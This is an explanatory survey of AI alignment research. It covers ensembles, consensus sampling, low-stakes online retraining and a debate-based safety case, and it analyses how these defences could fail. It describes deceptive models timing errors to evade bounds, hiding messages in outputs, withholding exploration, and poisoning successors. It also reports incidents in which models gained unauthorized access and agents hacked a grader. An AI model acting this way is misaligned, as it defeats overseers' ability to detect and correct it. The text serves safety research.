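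The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and they could easily have a common cause, such as a single false belief about what makes users vulnerable. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors correspond to changes that barely affect the training loss. Neither R nor F can be computed in practice. Tests alone could not show that R is small, though they could show that it is large.

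The argument also assumes realizability and a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior. It sets requirements for distinguishing claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm. Many individually acceptable answers might together pose a serious risk, so the safety of the whole sequence needs a separate argument.

### Progress by late 2026

The theory requires training the Predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, which makes it expensive to match the leading systems. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test the main components at scale. By September, it had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the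 world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guard that companies can attach to existing models.

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page presented the proposal, a non-technical overview, and a study of existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The study found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has masked part of their internal activity. Developers sometimes use such masking during training, so a deceptive model might infer from it that training is still under way.

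## Ensembles of neural networks in place of a mixture

The cautious imitator and Bengio's guard both compare every hypothesis in a top set, but nobody can list such a set for a large neural network. An ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks, is a substitute that takes less computation. The system acts if the networks agree and otherwise asks a human or abstains. This protects against a false prediction only if at least one network doesn't make it.

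### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the idea as a way to learn from fewer labels. A committee of learners trains on the same data, and the teacher then labels the input on which they disagree most. The paper analysed two toy problems. In the high-low game, the learner looks for a hidden number and hears only whether each guess is too high or too low. In the other, a perceptron (a very simple neural network) learns to copy another perceptron.

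The information gained per query stays above a fixed positive value, so the error falls exponentially with the number of queries. With randomly chosen inputs, the information gained per label tends to zero, and the error falls much more slowly, as an inverse power of the number of labels.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, studied a version of query by committee for inputs that arrive in a random stream. They proved that if a two-member committee gains at least some fixed amount of information per query, its prediction error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

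The high-low game shows how large the saving can be. Suppose the hidden number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each committee member is a random guess from the interval that the answers so far leave open, and the learner asks about an input only if it falls between two members. Each query then gives 0.84 bits on average, and after 20 queries the remaining interval is typically about 0.00001 wide. Twenty random labels would leave an interval about 0.1 wide, and matching the committee would take about 200,000. The committee does need many unlabelled inputs, because by the end only about one in 300,000 falls between the two guesses.

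Agreement within a small committee is weaker evidence than agreement among all remaining hypotheses. Assuming realizability, an answer shared by every remaining hypothesis must be correct. Before the first label, two random members of this committee agree on two thirds of inputs, and a quarter of those agreements are wrong. Ten members all agree on 18% of inputs, and one in twelve of those unanimous answers is wrong. Such errors are tolerable in query by committee because the method is designed for low average error rather than safety in every round.

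The members in this example are also random draws from the exact posterior. Networks trained by gradient descent may be much more alike than such draws.

### Robots that ask when their networks disagree

DAgger is a standard method for imitation learning. The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right actions, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced the single learner with an ensemble. The ensemble may act only if it passes two tests:

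- The variance of the networks' proposed actions is at most χ (the doubt rule).
- The squared distance between their average action and the expert's action is at most τ (the discrepancy rule).

The expert acts whenever a rule does not let the networks act. The first experiment used ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum. Menda and colleagues set each rule to let the networks act over the same total area of situations. Under the doubt rule, this area lay close to situations the expert had already labelled. Under the discrepancy rule, it was scattered over regions, many of them dangerous, where the networks matched the expert by chance.

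The second experiment used five small networks to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, over seven rounds of training. Because this task has no definition of failure, the experiment used the joint score of the expert and networks as a proxy for safety. For the same drop in that score, the doubt rule produced better networks than the discrepancy rule.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar situations as safe, an assumption that fails if the expert often has to pass close to danger. They also had no method for choosing χ and τ. The doubt rule alone allows an error of any size in a familiar situation if the networks all make the same error.

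The doubt rule also gives a single network that disagrees with the rest less influence than the cautious imitator's minimum rule does. Suppose the action is a single number, four of the five networks propose the same value and χ is 0.1. The fifth can differ by almost 0.8 before the expert takes over. Within that range, the robot's action moves only a fifth of the way towards the fifth network's proposal, whether that network is the only deceptive one or the only honest one.

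Later systems add other signals or drop the ensemble. ThriftyDAgger asks for help if its networks disagree or if its estimated chance of completing the task is low, and *Physical AI* (2026) points out that it depends on the accuracy of both estimates. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model's estimate of the robot's progress to decide when to hand control to a human, so the trigger doesn't have to be recalibrated whenever the robot's policy changes. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares several ways to score a robot's uncertainty, four of which measure disagreement between just two separately trained policies. Scores from a single policy mainly reflect how varied its actions are, and that variety may only mean that there are several good ways to do the task.

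*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses measured error rates instead of disagreement. A robot samples several possible actions, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each description is what the user wants, and the probability of "none of the above". Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of options that contains a right one with a chosen probability, such as 85%. If the set holds one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, a human takes control and the robot learns from the correction. In the experiments, the robot needed fewer of these interventions than with earlier methods in which either the human or the robot decides when to hand over control.

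The guarantee requires the calibration tasks to come from the same distribution as later tasks. A deceptive policy that behaved well throughout calibration could still fail on purpose afterwards.

### Consensus sampling

None of these robots has a guarantee against a malicious member of the ensemble. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove such a guarantee for a group of k generative models of which at least s are safe. It doesn't require knowing which models are safe, and the others may be arbitrarily bad.

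Their main example is a model that hides a secret message in an image. Such messages can be provably impossible to detect from the image alone. But the model that hid the message gives that exact image a far higher probability than ordinary models do. The algorithm uses this difference:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and lets it generate a response.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
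3. It divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accepts the response with this probability.
4. If it rejects the response, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and only three possible responses.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
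|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 50% |
| Safe B | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.393 | 0.245 | 62% |
| Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3% |

A model picked at random would give the unsafe response 31% of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 5 gives it 2.3% of the time and abstains 7.5% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, which is 5% in the example. The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe responses, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

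The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of generating a response is its average probability over all k models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of its s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over the unsafe responses and the R rounds gives the bound.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm outputs each response with the lowest probability that any model assigns it, and abstains otherwise. This is the cautious imitator's minimum rule, except that the algorithm abstains instead of querying. A larger s prevents a single bad model from blocking a response. With s = 1 and R = 5, for example, model 3 would block response A completely, and the algorithm would abstain 56% of the time.

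The algorithm also limits the unsafe models' influence because it behaves as if the safe models generated R responses and the unsafe ones could only choose one to return or return none. This choice carries at most log2(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, that is about 2.3 bits per answer, so leaking a 67-bit secret would take at least 29 answers. The bounds apply to one prompt at a time, and both the leaked information and the risk can build up over many prompts.

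### The need for overlap

An algorithm that always abstains is perfectly safe but useless. If more than half of the models are safe, Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of abstention is at most

(1 - Δ/s)^R

Δ, the overlap of the safe models, is the sum over all responses of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each response. In the example, the overlap is 0.30 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.70, so with five rounds the probability of abstaining is at most 12%. A stronger version of the theorem needs overlap among only some of the safe models. If one of five models is bad, two safe models with a high overlap are enough.

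More rounds reduce abstention but raise the upper bound on risk. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, keeping abstention below 5% may take 29 rounds, and the risk could then be as high as 29 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case.

Long texts are the main obstacle. Suppose two safe models write almost the same way, but at 500 points in a text they choose between two equally good wordings. At each point, independently of the others, one model picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other model picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is then less than 1 in 25,000, so the algorithm almost always abstains. Earlier experiments by other researchers found very little overlap between language models, even when the models were trained the same way.

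The problem is smaller for short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest letting several large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the response. They leave developing such methods to future work.

The algorithm was tested on 30 image prompts with an open image model, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a 20-digit number in each image. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, though with 30 prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. This was an easy test because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

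A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces abstention by storing rejected responses. If the algorithm accepts nothing in R rounds, it flips a coin and either abstains or returns one of them. This halves the abstention rate, but all the added responses are ones that the original test rejected.

Unlike a Bayesian mixture, consensus sampling doesn't need a prior or a true hypothesis among its models. It also doesn't learn, so an unsafe model stays in the group however often it tries to deviate. The guarantee depends on how many models are safe, and if all k models come from the same training method, they may all be safe or all be unsafe.

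### The dispute over gradient descent

In the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger at first objected that Cohen's theorems assume the trained model is a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian learner represents the training process, and that the hypotheses it compares are the models that training might produce. Hubinger accepted this and became more interested in the work, but still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

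A Bayesian learner keeps many models and tracks how well each one predicts, whereas gradient descent starts from one network and changes it gradually. Hubinger expected gradient descent to find only the most easily reached model that performs well, much as MAP prediction uses only the hypothesis with the most weight. If a deceptive model is easier to reach than the true one, having the true one somewhere in the space doesn't help. Hubinger also doubted that more computing power would lead developers to use a Bayesian method, because some local search would always be more efficient.

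Kosoy answered that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that, for some rich prior, it learns from a reasonable amount of data. Developers might find several plausible models by running gradient descent from different random weights or with added noise. They could also train a second network to make the opposite prediction and compare how hard the two were to train. Hubinger replied that networks from the same basic training process are likely to behave very similarly, and that larger networks seem to be even more alike.

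Vlad Mikulik raised a related worry that neural networks may share odd tendencies from their common architecture and data, so a whole ensemble could be wrong together without any coordination. He still thought an ensemble was safer than a single model. Cohen agreed that ensembles may have correlated errors and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

Cohen was less pessimistic about the search. People form several hypotheses even to understand an ambiguous remark, then ask a question to decide between them. Cohen argued that a search too weak to do this would be unlikely to produce human-level intelligence. Hubinger pointed out that evolution doesn't reason about hypotheses but still produced people who do. Gradient descent could similarly produce a network that compares many hypotheses internally, but the developers would then have to trust that single network to make the comparison.

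Kosoy proposed training such a network directly to recognize when it should ask. It would practise in artificial environments where the developers know the true probability q of each outcome. Asking would earn 0, and a prediction that gives each outcome a probability p would earn

1 - (1 - δ) × the largest value of (p + ε) / (q + ε)

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a perfect prediction gains 0.1, while assigning 1% probability to an impossible outcome can lose 8.9. This scoring strongly favors asking unless the network is confident. Kosoy presented the formula as a rough sketch.

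Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could still wait for a condition that never occurs in training, such as news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a very large number from a public challenge.

Christiano objected to the compute needed to run many models. With Kosoy's query rule, this compute grows with the weight ratio, so a ratio of 2^10 would multiply the compute per prediction by about a thousand. Smaller ensembles need less. Consensus sampling with three models and R = 5 needs at most five generated responses and 15 probability calculations per answer. But with so few models, the system relies heavily on their errors being different.

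### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements on language models mostly support Hubinger's expectation that trained networks make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models shared many errors even when they had neither in common, so ensembles of better models may be less diverse.

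Diversity also matters less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are a and b, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 - a) × b(1 - b))

Suppose two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both would accept 2.9%, and with 0.26, 2.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations for pairs from the same model family (0.36) and from different families (0.26), using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The models had higher error rates than in this example, and mixing families reduced shared acceptance of false claims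 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixing families raised it from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error. A competent deceptive model would presumably be consistent in this way.

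With three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if they were independent. All three may be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a general result of this kind and tests 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

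Models that fail on the same problem may still give different answers, so a system that compared answers might notice some of these failures. Shared errors are harder to notice when there are few possible answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models used as judges were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

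Shared errors hurt a majority vote more than they hurt a system that asks a human whenever the models disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A system that asked a human at every disagreement would therefore have missed at most 1.6% of the questions, though the human would have had to answer at least 14% of them.

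Choosing diverse members also helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how different two models are by how poorly their responses to the same prompts compress together. Under majority vote, five-model ensembles chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable ensembles chosen at random. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

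These studies all measured ordinary mistakes. Deceptive networks might be easier to catch. Cohen argued in 2021 that networks with different goals have to make different false predictions to achieve them, and this disagreement would cause a query. Koen Holtman replied with a case in which the deceptive models have different goals but the same first step. They all behave well until the demonstrator is distracted, then choose the action that kills the demonstrator. Cohen answered that with a low enough α, the true hypothesis is still in the top set and disagrees with them, so the learner queries in time.

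An ensemble has this protection only if training has produced at least one honest network. If each network independently had a 50% chance of being deceptive, the chance that all ten networks in an ensemble were deceptive would be about one in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that the training method always produces deceptive networks, the chance that every network is deceptive is at least 10%, however many the developers train.

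## Retraining a network online when no single error is fatal

If every network in an ensemble is deceptive, comparing them may reveal nothing. But where each error does little harm, developers could use a single network, let it make errors and retrain it on the results. In 2021, Christiano named the problem of aligning a network in this setting low-stakes alignment. He set aside the problem of avoiding catastrophes, which his earlier model of learning with catastrophes had addressed, because he could define the low-stakes problem more precisely.

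### Maximum loss and delay

A situation is low-stakes if all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that the system be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before retraining changes its behaviour.

The formal definition uses three numbers:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that one decision can change expected total utility, assuming that the AI behaves well in every later decision.
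- k is the delay, meaning that the network has learned from all but roughly the last k decisions.

The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most order

ρ × k × √T

Suppose an AI makes a million purchases for a company, worth $10 million in total, and retraining lags 100 purchases behind. Then k × √T is 100,000. Ignoring constants, the limit depends on ρ as follows:

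| Largest possible loss from one purchase (ρ) | Limit on the total loss | Compared with the $10 million at stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| $1 | $100,000 | 1% |
| $10 | $1 million | 10% |
| $100 | $10 million | 100% |
| $10 million | $1 trillion | 100,000 times as much |

The average purchase costs $10. If a single bad purchase can lose $100, the bound rules nothing out, because it is at least as large as the most the company could lose in total. The same happens with ρ at $10 once retraining lags 1,000 purchases behind. In general, an AI that lost ρ on every decision would lose ρ × T, so the bound rules nothing out unless the delay k is less than √T.

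### Why a perfect objective would suffice

Suppose developers could score each output by its true effect on expected utility, including all later effects. An aligned system would achieve a total of 100. The AI's first output lowers the best achievable total to 98, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third lowers it to 97. The final shortfall of 3 is the sum of the losses from each decision, 2 + 0 + 1. A learner with low regret on single decisions therefore has a small shortfall overall, even if its decisions have lasting effects.

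This argument doesn't require the network to behave well in unfamiliar situations. When the inputs change, the network may do badly for a while, but developers keep training it on the new data. A deceptive network that behaves well until a certain date can then lose up to ρ per decision until retraining corrects its behavior.

Nobody can score outputs perfectly, since some effects take years to appear. Christiano therefore expected to settle for the weaker goal of an AI that does as well as an aligned model, according to reasonable expectations at the time.

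A flawed objective can lead to disaster even if every decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin such a world if people didn't understand the steps. Each step would earn a good score, so more training would only reinforce the behaviour.

### From convex losses to neural networks

The √T in Christiano's goal comes from a theorem about gradient descent that Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003. After each round, the learner moves its parameters a small step against the gradient of that round's loss. Let w_t be the parameters in round t, g_t the gradient, η the step size and u the best fixed parameters. If no gradient is larger than G, then

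‖w_(t+1) - u‖² ≤ ‖w_t - u‖² - 2η × g_t·(w_t - u) + η²G²

If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, the learner's excess loss over u in round t is at most g_t·(w_t - u). Any substantial excess loss therefore moves the parameters closer to u. Summing over all rounds cancels the intermediate distances. If the allowed parameters are never more than D apart, this leaves

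regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The best step size is D/(G√T), which gives a regret of at most D × G × √T. If D and G equal 1, the regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per round. As in a Bayesian mixture, the total correction is limited, here because the distance to u is finite.

For convex losses, the limit on delay can also be better than Christiano's. Developers could run k learners in turn, each handling every kth decision, so that each learner gets its feedback before it acts again. The total regret is then of order ρ × √(k × T), which in the purchasing example is ten times smaller than Christiano's limit.

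The proof fails for a neural network because the loss is not a convex function of the network's parameters. Suppose the loss has two valleys, with minimum values of 0.5 and 0. If gradient descent starts at the bottom of the first valley, it stays there because the gradient is zero, and its regret after a million rounds is 500,000.

Christiano had no proof for networks, as he acknowledged, but he gave a heuristic argument. If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, that should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what the regret bound requires. The experiments he knew of fitted the theory, and he was prepared to change his mind if later ones did not.

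The bound therefore depends on the point Hubinger doubted in the debate about ensembles. He expected gradient descent to find whichever successful model is easiest to reach. If that model is deceptive, retraining might only teach it to behave well in the situations where it has already been caught.

The standard theorem also compares the learner with a model whose parameters are fixed, but the aligned model Christiano had in mind improves along with the network. He suggested comparing the network with modified versions of itself, as Taylor's first post on online learning did, or with the most capable aligned model at the end of training.

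Arun Suggala and Praneeth Netrapalli proved in 2019 that a learner can achieve a √T bound for nonconvex losses by repeatedly finding parameters that are nearly the best for all past data, with a random perturbation added to the loss. But gradient descent on a neural network cannot guarantee finding such parameters.

### A safety case based on debate

Christiano's argument assumes a good objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes one for systems whose work humans can't easily check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

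The setting is an AI company that uses an agent for AI research and wants to prevent sabotage, such as false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game almost as well as possible.
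2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit ε during use.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In the debate game, two AI debaters argue about an answer, and a human or a model of human judgement decides who wins. In the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, a "prover" breaks its case into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns probabilities to them. The aim is to make honesty the best strategy for both, even against an argument whose flaw neither debater could find in a reasonable time. This version works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Otherwise it returns no answer, which is safe but useless.

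The sketch relies on online training for its third claim. An agent might be honest in training and change its behaviour once in use, so the developers use debate to judge every answer and action, and retrain the agent every k steps with the same rewards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for rarely considering how to reduce hazards over a system's whole life. The developers can't avoid that issue here, because the sketch's argument no longer holds once they stop retraining.

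Since debate is an imperfect objective, Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's bound:

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If k is 100 and ε′ is 0.001, the two terms are equal after 10 billion decisions. After that, the second term, which comes from the errors that debate fails to penalize, is the larger one. The limit on the average loss per decision never falls below ρ/1,000.

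### How many errors the setting can tolerate

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if the agent chose its errors deliberately. Successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and the developers must show that the agent can't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.001, and sabotage takes Z = 30 errors. The agent then averages 10 errors per run. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run would be about 1 in 4 million. But a deceptive agent could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others, which gives the same average. A limit on the average therefore shows only that the chance of sabotage is at most 10/30, or one third. To bring this bound below 1 in 1,000, the developers would need an error rate below 3 in a million.

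Retraining during a run could interrupt such a burst, if debate reveals the errors. The developers also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it is judged true in every debate. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop sabotage from accumulating over many runs. Buhl and colleagues list ways this could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same system. Online training might also make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm.

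### A network that withholds exploration

The first claim fails if the network deliberately avoids trying some strategies during training, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. The theorem about gradient descent assumes that the learner receives the gradient of the loss in every round, but in reinforcement learning, training can strengthen a strategy only after the network has tried it.

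Suppose a debater wins half of its debates, but could win 90% with a counterargument that it uses only once in a billion debates. A million training debates then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that counterargument. The success rate stays at 50%, and training appears to have finished. Online training doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on data from the same restricted behaviour.

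The judge may keep rewarding a false answer if the counterargument that would expose it is missing. The limit on errors then no longer follows, because the second claim assumes best play and the agent has not reached it. Christiano's definition assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random, but random words will almost never form a specific good argument.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold exploration and found that the models could resist reinforcement learning. However, monitors could detect these models, and supervised training on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities.

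Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the network isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to obtain a robust one. One idea is to train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Another is to keep training the estimator while the prover stays fixed. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that it wasn't withholding exploration.

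An exploration guarantee would concern only whether the network could earn substantially more reward, so it would not require a definition of deception or a way to read the network's goals. The guarantee is useful only if the reward favours honesty, so the human judgements behind the debates must not have large systematic errors.

Buhl and colleagues write that the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques". In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims fail because retraining after a fatal error is too late. One of their ideas is to generate many candidate actions and train on them before carrying any out. They expect this to repair the third claim better than the fourth, since even a rare error could be fatal.

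### Whether deployed systems are low-stakes

Whether the low-stakes condition holds depends on the environment as well as the network. The same model may meet it when recommending films but not when it can change a company's servers. Christiano offered the condition as a simplification to isolate one part of alignment, and did not expect it to hold for AI in general.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI company assesses its own models, makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible threats. For most reversible threats, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some where monitors could see them, and that staff would then contain the problem. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that ten attempts all escape notice is under 3%, compared with 70% for a single irreversible attempt.

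The irreversible threats include a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic thinks these threats would probably be stopped too, but has to argue for this separately. Its list of threats also includes a model poisoning its successors' training data, which would directly violate Christiano's condition because retraining would then spread the problem.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version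 of the report.

In Christiano's bound, ρ may therefore be small because the models can't yet do much damage, rather than because anything around them would limit the damage. A more capable model in the same position would have a larger ρ. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

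The delay k can also be long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

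Developers can't train a model on an error they haven't noticed. If a system made a million decisions a month and every error took seven months to find, k would be 7 million. Christiano's bound would then exclude nothing until the system had made 49 trillion decisions, which would take about 4 million years. Even the better bound for convex losses would exclude nothing for the first seven months.

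In another 2026 incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This happened in a test, but online training also relies on a grading process that the network can't manipulate.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They think known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, although controlling more capable agents will take further research. On this reading, the incidents were the kind of errors that low-stakes alignment can tolerate, provided companies learn from them faster than the agents improve.

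Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is less confident that anyone could tell. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and bounding the risk is hard even over months. Without such a bound, developers have no reliable value of ρ to put into the formula.

They could instead lower ρ by design, as the debate sketch does with its offline data centre and regular resets. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies often run models internally without safeguards. Buhl and colleagues designed their safety case for internal research, which is also where a model could most easily reach the code and data that train its successors.
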